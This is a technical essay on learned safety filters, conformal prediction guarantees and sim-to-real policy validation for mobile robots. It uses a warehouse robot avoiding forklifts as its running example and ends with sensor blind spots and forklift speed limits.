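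These are large improvements, but 15 trials is a very small sample. Four failures in 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8% to 55%. Even 8% would be far too high for a robot working among forklifts.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the model could not predict how the M&M's bags would move. A warehouse could have the same problem with a familiar-looking carton that is much heavier than usual.

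### UNISafe: unfamiliar situations count as failures

A world model can be least accurate in the situations where the safety filter is most needed. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump out of the area to somewhere safe, so the filter detects no danger.

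Their filter, UNISafe, treats high model uncertainty as a failure in its own right. To measure uncertainty, it trains several small networks, five for the arm and ten for the car, to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a bell curve. If all the curves are wide but agree, the outcome is probably just random. If they lie far apart, the networks have seen too little data to settle the question. UNISafe computes a number $u$ that measures only this disagreement, and changes the failure score to

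$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new score is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The value function is then trained as before, so the robot learns to turn back before it gets into an unfamiliar situation.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction, with 30 held-out recordings for a Jenga task. For each recording, they found the level that 90% of its uncertainty values stayed below, then used the 28th smallest of these levels as $\epsilon$. If a new recording comes from the same source as the old ones, there is at least a 90% chance that uncertainty will exceed the threshold in no more than a tenth of its steps.

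UNISafe's calibration limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often UNISafe fails to flag unfamiliar ones, because the calibration recordings contain none.

In the Jenga task, a real Franka arm had to pull a block out of a tower and put it on top. Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This is the strongest result for any of these filters on a real robot. However, the test included only failed attempts, so it shows little about how often UNISafe would block a good one.

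In a simulation with 1,000 random starts, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping any. It failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode the planner in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and the share of unfinished tasks rose from 1% to 8%. With a different planner, the ordinary filter raised failures from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe lowered them to 15% but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

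More data can reduce the need for UNISafe. With 50 random drives added to 1,000 careful ones, the ordinary filter for the simulated car misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 or more random drives, the two filters were equally accurate. A warehouse could easily record more ordinary traffic, but near-collisions with forklifts would still be rare in the data.

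It's also harder to avoid unfamiliar situations in traffic than in Jenga. The tower moves only when the arm touches it, so the arm can avoid surprises by holding still. A forklift with an unusual load can come round the corner whatever the robot does, and then every action may exceed the threshold, including braking. Seo and colleagues propose halting in such cases. Halting in a forklift's path satisfies passive safety but may not prevent a collision.

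### Errors near the boundary

Even large errors in the learned value function are harmless if it still correctly classifies the robot's state as safe or unsafe. Small errors matter near the boundary between the two, though they would not matter with the robot 10 m away. At 2 m/s, with brakes that act immediately, the robot at the crossing needs 1 m to stop. If the value function overestimates the remaining room by 25 cm, the filter starts braking 75 cm from the forklift's strip, and the robot reaches the strip at 1 m/s. If it underestimates the room by 25 cm, the robot just stops early.

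Average accuracy is a poor measure of a filter's safety. In the test with the simulated car, the latent filter misclassified 0.3% of all states as safe, which was 1.4% of the unsafe states. A planner that minimizes travel time will also spend a lot of time near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, because the shortest permitted path often runs along it.

Engineers can raise the threshold for $V$ to leave a margin. If someone proved that $V$ is never too high by more than 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 would compensate for that error. Without such a bound, engineers have to choose the threshold by trial and error.

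*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how these errors arise. In one simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Ordinary inaccuracies in the world model shifted the boundary, so the latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

UNISafe failed in a test where a simulated car entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Its uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car crashed, because its networks had all learned from the same recordings and agreed on a wrong prediction. The same could happen when a warehouse robot brakes on an oily floor.

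Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. When recent errors are larger, it searches a larger region around the predicted latent state for the lowest value of $V$. They tested it in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the older filters, which included UNISafe. Ten steps took two thirds of a second, in which a forklift at 3 m/s travels 2 m. The new filter has no formal safety guarantee either, and it can react only after a prediction has proved wrong.

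### Smoother corrections with latent barrier functions

Switching to the safety policy can leave the robot stuck. A control barrier function would help by making smaller corrections, but it requires a value that falls gradually as the robot gets closer to danger. A classifier's score tends to jump from clearly safe to clearly failed, so the value function rates almost every action as equally safe until just before a failure.

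Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, prove that the steepness of the value function is limited by that of the score:

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1, \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

Here $L_V$, $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the value function, the score and the system's motion over one time step. A smooth score therefore gives a smooth value function if $\gamma L_f < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, as in UNISafe, $L_f$ must be below about 1.0001, which rules out most systems in which small differences grow.

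Their method, LatentCBF, trains the classifier with a penalty that keeps its slope moderate between safe and failed examples. It also trains the value function on a mixture of the planner's actions and the safety policy's. Otherwise the value function would know little about the actions it has to judge, since a safety policy may never even try to grasp the bag. During operation, the filter samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies

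$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ge \alpha\,\big(V(z) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the estimated value after action $a$, $\epsilon$ is now a small safety margin, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.85$, an action may use up at most 15% of the remaining value above the margin.

Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the Skittles task, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the arm spilled candy in 62% of trials. No filter allowed a spill in its 60 trials, but the switching filter stalled in 62%, so the arm still succeeded in only 38%. With LatentCBF, the smoother filter, it succeeded in 80%. LatentCBF made the robot more useful, but the test could not show whether it was also safer, because even a filter that fails in 5% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 60 trials without a spill.

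### What the latent state leaves out

All these filters can react only to information the encoder keeps. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze and a block in its way that was clearly visible to the camera. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

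A filter on the planner's 192-number latent state could not tell the scenes apart in any of the pairs. The encoder had learned to predict the next latent state and to infer the ball's pushes, and it could apparently do both without representing the block. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped in only 10% of pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, a filter judged 86% of pairs correctly.

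Mootz and colleagues set each filter to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions. The filter on the planner's latent state met this target but accepted 15% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block. It also stopped the ball so often that the ball reached only 39% of reachable goals, compared with 72% when the filter had its own encoder or when there was no filter. A filter can therefore meet its overall target and still miss far more of the hazards from one kind of obstacle, such as a forklift. The result comes from one maze and one world model, but it is a strong argument for giving the filter its own encoder.

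A runtime monitor that reads only the same latent state as the filter may not help. In *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), a cart balances a pole, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 seconds in one run and 9.0 in the other. The model of the pole was exact throughout, so there was no prediction error to detect.

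The same work proves when safety in the latent space does carry over to the real system. It extends *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), which had accounted for errors in the latent model. The required margin is

$$\frac{L e}{\alpha} + D.$$

In this formula, $L$ is the steepness of the latent barrier function, $e$ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the barrier may fall. $D$ is the largest drop in real safety between situations that the encoder cannot distinguish. Suppose the barrier measures clearance in metres, with $L = 0.5$ m per latent unit, $e = 0.2$ units per second and $\alpha = 1$ per second, so the first term is 0.1 m. If the encoder also confuses a forklift 3 m away with one at 2.5 m, $D$ is at least 0.5 m, and the filter needs a margin of at least 0.6 m.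 If the encoder omits the forklift, $D$ becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful.

The proof also requires that the barrier never overstates the safety of the reference situation chosen for each latent state, and that the barrier condition still holds after adding the margin. *From Points to Sets* (2026) checks a barrier over a set of possible latent states. This allows for errors in the estimated state, but it cannot restore information that the encoder discarded.

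One remedy is to train the encoder and the safety certificate together, in the hope that the encoder will keep the information the certificate needs. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) mentions learning the world model jointly with latent barrier certificates, which are functions meant to prove that the system stays in a safe region. The evidence on joint training is mixed. It hardly helped in the maze, but it worked well for the cart when the training also required the encoder to preserve the cart's position. The typical estimate of $D$ fell from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the centre of the track has a safety value of 1. The estimated margin left some usable room for 29 of 30 encoders trained this way, and for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on the track. These encoders received exact physical states instead of images. The estimates came from samples, so even the encoders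 with usable room were not certified.

A warehouse robot could sensibly use a latent filter to protect its load and a hand-written filter to avoid forklifts. The hand-written filter should have its own sensors and be able to override the latent one. An error in the latent filter could then damage a stack of cartons, but it would not invalidate the proof about collisions. The two filters can still conflict, since braking hard for a forklift may topple a tall box. A good latent filter could make this rarer by slowing the robot before it reaches a corner.

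## What does a statistical guarantee on a learned world model promise?

Engineers can measure a world model's error on recordings, but they cannot prove an upper limit on it for every image a camera might take. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a guarantee. It uses held-out recordings, which were not used in training, to set an error bound. The probability that the next prediction's error exceeds this bound is at most a level the engineers choose. The method works for any model, even an inaccurate one, and requires no knowledge of its inner workings.

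### A bound from nineteen recordings

Suppose a learned model predicts where the forklift will be when the robot's tail leaves the strip, 2.1 seconds after the forklift comes into view. The model has learned that drivers slow to 2 m/s for the corner, so it predicts the forklift will still be 1.8 m from the robot's path. Engineers compare such predictions with 19 held-out recordings. In 18 of them, the error is at most 44 cm. In the other, the driver keeps going at 3 m/s and the prediction is off by 2.1 m.

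For a bound that holds with 90% probability, the engineers take the 18th smallest error, which is 44 cm. If the next crossing is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20 errors. It exceeds 44 cm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The gap will therefore be at least 1.36 m with 90% probability, so the robot can drive on.

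In general, with $n$ held-out errors and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. UNISafe's uncertainty threshold, the 28th smallest of 30 levels, follows the same formula. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call this version split conformal prediction. They point out that the guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the bound may then be too wide to be useful.

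What the robot does at the crossing depends on $\alpha$. For a 95% guarantee, the bound is the largest error, 2.1 m. This is more than the predicted gap, so the robot has to brake. For a 99% guarantee, $k$ would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ recordings, which is 99 for a 99% guarantee.

The 90% bound would still be 44 cm if the largest error had been 21 m. Conformal prediction limits how often errors exceed the bound but not by how much. In this example, the robot would have been hit in the one recording that the bound leaves out.

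### What has to be exchangeable

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that new data and calibration data could be swapped without changing their joint probability. Independent crossings in unchanging traffic satisfy this assumption, but successive steps of one crossing do not. If a driver is in a hurry, the model will probably be wrong at all eight steps, so the eight errors contain little more information than one.

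One remedy is to give each recording a single score, such as the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths at any time, which Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. A bound on this score covers the whole path, so 19 recordings are enough for a finite 95% bound, however many steps each one has. But the recordings have to show how people respond to the robot's current behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with pedestrians who face an accelerating one.

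### From one-step errors to a safe plan

*Pixels to Proofs* builds conformal prediction into SLS², a planner that works with camera images and a latent world model. The abbreviation comes from system level synthesis, a method that designs a plan together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations from it. In the safety tests, the latent state had 10 or 24 numbers, which consisted of the encoder's output for the current image and the change in that output since the previous image.

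SLS² takes four steps to get from prediction errors to a plan:

1. It scores one-step errors. If the model $f$ predicts the next latent state from state $s$ and action $u$, and the real next state is $s^+$, the error is $e = s^+ - f(s,u)$. The score is $r = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the usual size of errors in each direction. An error counts for more in a direction where the model is usually accurate.
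2. It sets a bound. For a plan of $T$ steps with a total failure probability of $\delta$, each step may fail with probability $\delta/T$. The conformal bound $q$ for that probability defines an ellipsoid of possible errors, $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le q$.
3. It calculates how these errors could add up along the plan, allowing for the controller's corrections. The result is a tube, a sequence of reachable sets around the planned path.
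4. It tightens the constraints, so that the whole tube, and not only the planned path, stays out of the forbidden region.

The tightened constraint at step $k$ is

$$g(\zeta_k) + \eta + \tau_k \le 0.$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the planned latent state, and $g$ is a learned score that is negative for allowed states. The margin $\eta$ accounts for errors in that score, and $\tau_k$ is the most that a deviation within the tube could raise the score.

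The controller's corrections can make the tube much narrower. Suppose a robot following a path beside a rack can drift sideways by up to 5 cm per step. Without corrections, the tube extends 40 cm to each side after eight steps. If the controller cancels half of the deviation at each step, the tube extends 5 cm, then 7.5 cm, then 8.75 cm, and never reaches 10 cm. But the robot cannot correct a forklift's path, so it can only respond by changing its own, within the limits of its brakes and steering.

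Dividing $\delta$ by $T$ is safe because the probability that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. This holds even if failures tend to come together. The price is more data, since a finite bound now requires

$$n \ge \frac{T}{\delta} - 1.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and $T = 20$, this requires at least 399 calibration samples, and with exactly 399 the bound is the largest error among them. The eight-step crossing would need 159. Twenty recordings of 20 steps each contain 400 transitions, but these are not 400 independent samples because steps within a recording are related. This approach needs more data, but it lets the planner combine steps into plans that nobody has recorded.

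*Pixels to Proofs* used between 40,000 and 100,000 transitions to set $q$, far more than this minimum. It allowed a failure probability of 10% on two tasks and 40% on a third, in which two arms move a rope. If the 40% applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% probability that the rope's latent state stays in the tube. If it applies to each of the ten steps, the failure probabilities add up to far more than 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing.

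### The theorem's three premises

Theorem 1 in *Pixels to Proofs* states that the real latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that:

- the score of each new error, with the controller running, is exchangeable with the calibration scores;
- the ellipsoid of possible errors at each state the robot actually reaches fits inside the one that the planner used;
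- the controller keeps the linearized system inside the tube for every error in the planner's ellipsoids.

Exchangeability is the hardest premise to satisfy. The method requires held-out calibration data, but in the experiments these data came from the same expert recordings used to train the models. If a model was fitted to the transitions used for calibration, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new transitions. In the extreme case, a model that had memorized its training data would get an error bound of zero.

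The planner also behaves differently from the experts. It obeys constraints they did not have and, like any optimizer, may favour actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. As a precaution, SLS² keeps the whole tube inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states. This makes unfamiliar states less likely, but an unusual action in a familiar state can still cause a large error.

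Whether the ellipsoids fit depends on how SLS² chooses their shape. On two of the three tasks it used the same ellipsoid everywhere, so the premise held automatically, but one size had to cover both easy and difficult situations. On the third task, a network predicted a different ellipsoid for each state and action. The planner used the ellipsoids along the planned path, but those along the real path could have been larger.

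The third premise concerns a simplified system, in which SLS² replaces the neural network with a linear approximation near the planned path. If a robot moves half a metre per step, a heading error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) reduces its forward progress by 2.5 mm, and an error of 0.5 radians reduces it by 6 cm. A linear approximation ignores both losses. The proof does not account for the difference between the network and its approximation, so it supports the tube only if the network is almost linear across the tube's width, or if someone bounds the difference and adds that bound to the ellipsoids.

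Even when all three premises hold, the guarantee covers a very short time. The tubes were five steps long on one task and ten on the others, or between a tenth and half a second at the recording rates, while the robot at the crossing needs 1.25 seconds to react and stop. Unlike a predictive safety filter, SLS² also doesn't require a plan to end in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, so a safe plan could lead to a state from which no safe plan exists.

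The failure probability applies to every new plan. If a robot made 1,000 crossings a day with a 95% guarantee for each, it could leave its tube 50 times a day without contradicting the theorem. Most of these deviations might be harmless, but the theorem does not show that.

### From the latent tube to the real obstacle

Theorem 1 is about latent states, so physical safety also depends on the classifier that decides which latent states are forbidden. In the tests, the classifier learned from rendered images of allowed and forbidden positions, labeled using the simulator's exact rule.

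SLS² calibrates its margin $\eta$ using only held-out forbidden images. Some of these images received scores that would have counted as safe, so SLS² sets $\eta$ high enough that at most a chosen share of forbidden images will still pass as safe. This is again conformal prediction, which assumes that the forbidden states the robot encounters are exchangeable with the calibration images.

A planner makes that assumption doubtful, because it searches for states that pass. SLS² starts each search with 512 or 2,048 random action sequences and improves on them several times. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a similar threshold for a robot that must not spill a bottle. If whole trajectories are exchangeable, the probability that the filter accepts an action that would cause a spill is at most the chosen value. Exchangeability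 is more plausible there because the proposed actions come from a fixed policy that doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes.

Another problem with the classifier's guarantee is that it limits the share of forbidden states that are accepted. A warehouse whose robot enters only accepted states needs to know what share of those states are forbidden.

### Thirty-five trials per task

The safety tests ran in simulation, with 35 different starts and goals per task for SLS². In Reacher, an arm had to keep its second joint out of a range of angles. In Cube, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. The table gives the share of trials without a violation.

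| Task | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94.29% | 30.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69.44% | 37.14% | 54.29% |

The most informative comparison is with the same planner without the tubes. It used the same world model and classifier and also stayed in familiar regions, but it ignored prediction errors. Adding the tubes made a large difference on Cube and Rope. The latent safety filter, an implementation of the method by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, did worse on Rope than no filter. This suggests that its value function was badly wrong on that task, and the result is only weak evidence against latent filters in general.

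With zero violations in 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. With two violations, as on Cube, it could be as high as about 17%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a violation.

The trials also don't confirm the theorem. On Rope, SLS² did much better than a 60% guarantee requires, but this could be because leaving the tube rarely leads to a collision.

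In a hardware test in *Pixels to Proofs*, two robot arms stretched and moved a rope to match a picture. The test ran the planner without the tubes and safety constraints, so it shows that the world model can guide real arms but not that SLS² keeps them safe. Speed would also be a problem, because planning with tubes took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step on a fast graphics processor. A simulation can be paused during planning, but a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 0.7 to 1.3 m in that time.

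### Predicting the chance of staying safe

Conformal prediction can also help estimate how likely a robot is to stay safe, without choosing its actions. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, do this from camera images. In one design, a world model predicts future latent states and a second network classifies them as safe or unsafe. They tested this design and several alternatives on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane.

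Yes-or-no predictions were not reliable enough. For the physical car, even the best of eight designs wrongly predicted safety in about a quarter of the unsafe cases when looking 30 frames ahead, and in more than a third at 90 frames. Mao and colleagues therefore predict a probability and calibrate it, so that about 90% of the cases with a predicted 90% chance of safety turn out safe.

To bound the remaining error, they divide the predictions into bins and draw many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they compare the average predicted chance of safety with the share of cases that were safe. The conformal bound on these differences becomes the bin's error bound. With a target of 95%, the bounds held for 96.2% of test errors for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and 98.5% for the physical car. The average bounds were 0.09, 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. For the physical car, a predicted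 chance of 90% would typically mean a true average chance of safety between 84% and 96%.

The guarantee applies to the average across a group of predictions, not to any single prediction. If the model predicts 95% safety for each of ten crossings, the robot could be certain to be safe in nine and have only a 50% chance of being safe in the tenth. The bound could be correct for the group even though the robot has a 50% chance of a collision in that crossing.

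The guarantee also depends on the data in the bins. All the random samples come from the same recordings, so the bound accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for a change in traffic. Mao and colleagues measured the effect of a change in data on the racing car's image evaluator. It classified 0.4% of unsafe cases as safe on normal images, but 53% on predicted images that looked very different from the training data. Adjusting the evaluator during operation, without new labels, reduced the 53% to 7%.

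### Policies trained in a simulator

A site may also want to use a simulator to train a new driving policy, the rule by which the robot chooses actions. The site then has to decide whether the policy is safe enough for the real floor, even though the simulator may be wrong. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test the new policy on recordings of the old one before the new policy has controlled the robot.

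The Dejavu method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old policy did. Suppose the old policy slows down at a corner 80% of the time and keeps its speed 20% of the time, while the new policy does each half of the time. A recording in which the robot kept its speed then counts $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times, and one in which it slowed down counts $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times. If near misses happen in 1% of fast crossings and 0.1% of slow ones, the weighted average is 0.55%, exactly the new policy's rate. The calculation doesn't use the simulator, so a bad simulator cannot invalidate the result.

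The old policy must sometimes do what the new one would do. If the old policy always brakes at the corner, its recordings contain no information about driving on. Weights also multiply from step to step, so eight steps with a weight of 2.5 each give a combined weight of more than 1,500. Dejavu therefore assumes a known limit on the combined weight, so in practice the new policy must not differ too much from the old one.

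To decide when there are enough recordings, Dejavu uses a betting scheme. It starts with an imaginary capital of $K_0 = 1$ and updates it after each recording:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big).$$

$Y_n$ is the weighted cost of the recording, $m$ is the permitted average cost on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet. The capital grows when costs are below the limit. If the new policy's true average cost were above the limit, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ would be at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the policy passes once the capital reaches 20. Engineers can check after every batch of recordings and stop as soon as the policy passes.

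Dejavu also divides a fixed total failure probability among all future tests, so the guarantee covers every policy the site will ever install. In the experiments, the chance that any of these policies, including the initial one, would exceed the cost limit was at most 10%. On three simulated tasks with deliberately overoptimistic training simulators, Dejavu kept to this guarantee and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. It had up to 10 million steps of data from the target environment. At four steps per second, that would be 29 days of continuous driving for one robot, or about a day for a fleet of 30.

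*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) deals with a robot that keeps learning during operation. Its method, SOOPER, uses a cautious policy, for example one from a simulator, as a fallback. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot took the action and then followed the cautious policy. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, the robot may take an action with an estimate of 0.5, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 0.7.

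Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, but their proof needs stronger assumptions than Dejavu does. The cautious policy has to be safe for every plausible model, which requires a bound on the gap between simulator and reality. Random disturbances have to follow a normal distribution, and the system's response has to change gradually, at a known maximum rate. The last two assumptions don't fit a forklift driver who either stops or keeps going very well.

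Both guarantees limit an average cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision. Suppose each time step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1. Over a hundred crossings, a robot that touches an obstacle for one step in each of ten crossings has the same average cost as a robot that pushes against an obstacle for ten steps in a single crossing, but its collision rate is ten times as high. A site that wants to limit collisions can define the cost as 1 for any crossing with a collision and 0 for all others.

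### Averages that hide the forklift

The probability in a conformal guarantee is an average in two ways. The first is over calibration sets. The 90% bound from 19 recordings is right 90% of the time if engineers repeat the whole procedure with new recordings each time, but a site runs it only once. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives about an 8% chance that this bound covers less than 80% of future crossings. With 1,000 recordings, the true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. A site that wants to be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of crossings can use the largest error from 59 recordings as its bound.

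The guarantee also averages over all types of crossing, and more recordings of the same kind do not change that. Angelopoulos and Bates call this marginal coverage. In their example, two groups make up 90% and 10% of a population, and a method that is always right about the large group and always wrong about the small one has 90% coverage. Similarly, if a forklift is present in 2% of warehouse crossings, a model that is wrong whenever a forklift appears and right whenever the aisle is empty has 98% coverage, which satisfies a 95% guarantee.

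The robot needs conditional coverage, meaning that the bound holds with the stated probability in each situation. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this cannot be guaranteed for every input in general. Engineers can easily achieve it for a few groups chosen in advance by calibrating each group separately. A 95% bound for forklift encounters then needs at least 19 recorded encounters, or about 950 crossings if 2% of them involve a forklift. A 99% bound needs at least 99 encounters, or about 5,000 crossings. If each of the eight steps gets its own share of the 1% allowed error, as in SLS², the minimum rises to 799 encounters, or about 40,000 crossings.

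A busy site could collect that much data, but forklift encounters may still be too broad a group. Because most of them are harmless, a bound for the whole group can fail every time a driver cuts the corner. If one driver in a hundred does this, recording 99 examples would take about half a million crossings. The passive safety distance doesn't need these recordings, because its proof already covers drivers who cut the corner.

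## What does real warehouse traffic do that the certified model leaves out?

The passive safety proof covers a driver who cuts a corner, but only if the forklift stays below the assumed top speed, the robot detects all of it, and the robot's brakes work as specified. Each of these assumptions fails at times in real warehouses. Nobody knows how often, because there are very few public records of traffic that includes both mobile robots and forklifts.

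### A forklift at 4 m/s

The robot in the aisle assumes that forklifts never exceed 2.2 m/s (about 8 km/h). That is a plausible site rule, but most forklifts can go faster. *Advancing Digital Twin-Based Collision Avoidance* (Moldovan, Ulrich and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 km/h as the common top speed in Europe. Conger, a forklift dealer, says a common truck can reach 10 mph (16 km/h), but many businesses limit speeds to 5 mph (8 km/h). *Multispectral Benchmark Dataset and Baseline for Forklift Collision Avoidance* cites a recommended indoor maximum of 10 km/h and mentions companies that allow only 5 km/h.

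In these cases, the forklift stays below the limit only if the driver obeys it. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, advises sites to measure how fast vehicles travel before setting a limit, and warns that drivers will be tempted to ignore one that is unreasonably slow. In Forkliftaction's *Formula Forkilft* (2016), the director of a vehicle-monitoring company claims to have seen camera footage of forklift drivers racing each other. This is an anecdote from someone with a product to sell, but it is easy to believe that some drivers exceed the limit.

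Suppose a driver comes straight at the robot at 4.0 m/s, which is 14.4 km/h:

1. The gap is just over 4.98 m. The filter calculates with 2.2 m/s and lets the robot accelerate.
2. In the next 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.15 m and the forklift 0.40 m. The gap shrinks to 4.43 m, and the robot is now moving at 1.55 m/s.
3. The filter finds the gap too short, so the robot brakes at 1 m/s². The vehicles touch when the distances they cover add up to the remaining gap:

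$$1.55\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 + 4.0\,t = 4.43.$$

4. This gives $t = 0.87$ seconds, so contact follows about one second after the decision. The robot is still moving at about 0.7 m/s.

This is exactly the event that passive safety rules out, yet the proof contains no error. With the forklift's real speed in the formula, the robot would have needed a gap of 7.95 m. Each additional metre per second of forklift speed adds 1.65 m:

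| Forklift speed | Example | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | strict site limit | 3.65 m |
| 8 km/h (2.2 m/s) | the proof's assumption | 4.98 m |
| 10 km/h | recommended indoor maximum | 5.94 m |
| 14.4 km/h (4.0 m/s) | the speeding driver | 7.95 m |
| 15 km/h | common top speed in Europe | 8.23 m |

The longer distance would not necessarily have prevented the collision. Starting from 7.95 m, the robot would have stopped just as the forklift reached it, so a driver who never braked would have hit a stationary robot at 4.0 m/s instead of a moving one at a closing speed of 4.7 m/s. The main benefit is another 0.7 seconds for the driver to react. A driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 8 m to stop from 4.0 m/s, so passive friendly safety would require almost 16 m.

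Engineers could set $V$ to 4.0 m/s from the start. The robot would then have to slow to 0.95 m/s at a gap of 4.98 m, even when every driver keeps to the limit.

### Forks above and below the laser

The proof uses the distance to the nearest point of the forklift, which is often the tip of a fork. Many mobile robots measure distance with a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane near the floor. *Obstacle detection*, a manual page from the robot maker Mobile Industrial Robots, puts this plane 200 mm above the floor. The scanners detect only objects that cross it. The page lists overhangs above that height and pallets below it among the things the robot cannot reliably detect.

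The scanner can detect the body of a truck but miss its forks, even when the driver follows the site rules. One of the rules in *LogiScope-VQA* requires drivers to travel with the forks about 15 cm above the ground, which is 5 cm below the scanner's plane. A driver who breaks this rule by travelling with raised forks may carry them above the plane, where the scanner can also miss them.

Measuring the distance to a truck's body instead of its forks can use up the whole safety margin. If the forks are 0.9 m long and the robot measures 4.98 m to the body, the real gap is 4.08 m. Even if the driver keeps to 2.2 m/s, the forks can reach the robot after 1.3 seconds, while the robot is still moving at about 0.4 m/s.

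Cameras only partly cover the blind spot. MiR warns that its 3D cameras detect objects only in front of the robot and do not reliably detect thin ones such as pallet forks. It tells customers not to count these cameras as a safety measure in their risk assessments. Small sensors at the robot's corners can detect low forks beside a parked robot, but they are off by default, and their range is too short for a moving robot to stop in time.

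Bostelman and Shackleford (2008) reported this problem in *Performance Measurements of a 3D Imager and Color Camera Viewing Forklift Tines*. They pushed an early 3D camera towards a pair of forks at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The camera detected the forks well from about 1.2 m but mostly missed them from 3.7 m. The robot in the aisle needs 1.35 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, so detection at 1.2 m would be too late.

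The floor caused so many false readings that the software ignored everything below about 25 cm. In two of the tests with the forks at that height, the software never detected them. Fluorescent paint on the forks and white board on the floor raised the detection rate to between 67% and 100%. The lowest rate was in the fastest run, at about 0.5 m/s. Sensors have improved a great deal since 2008, but their range still depends on the target. In *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, Chen (2026), an engineer at a sensor maker, advises buyers to use the detection range for the relevant reflectivity and lighting instead of the advertised maximum.

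Setup errors are another risk. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, reports that users sometimes enter the wrong dimensions for a scanner's detection zones. A safety proof based on a 5 m zone does not apply if the user entered 4 m.

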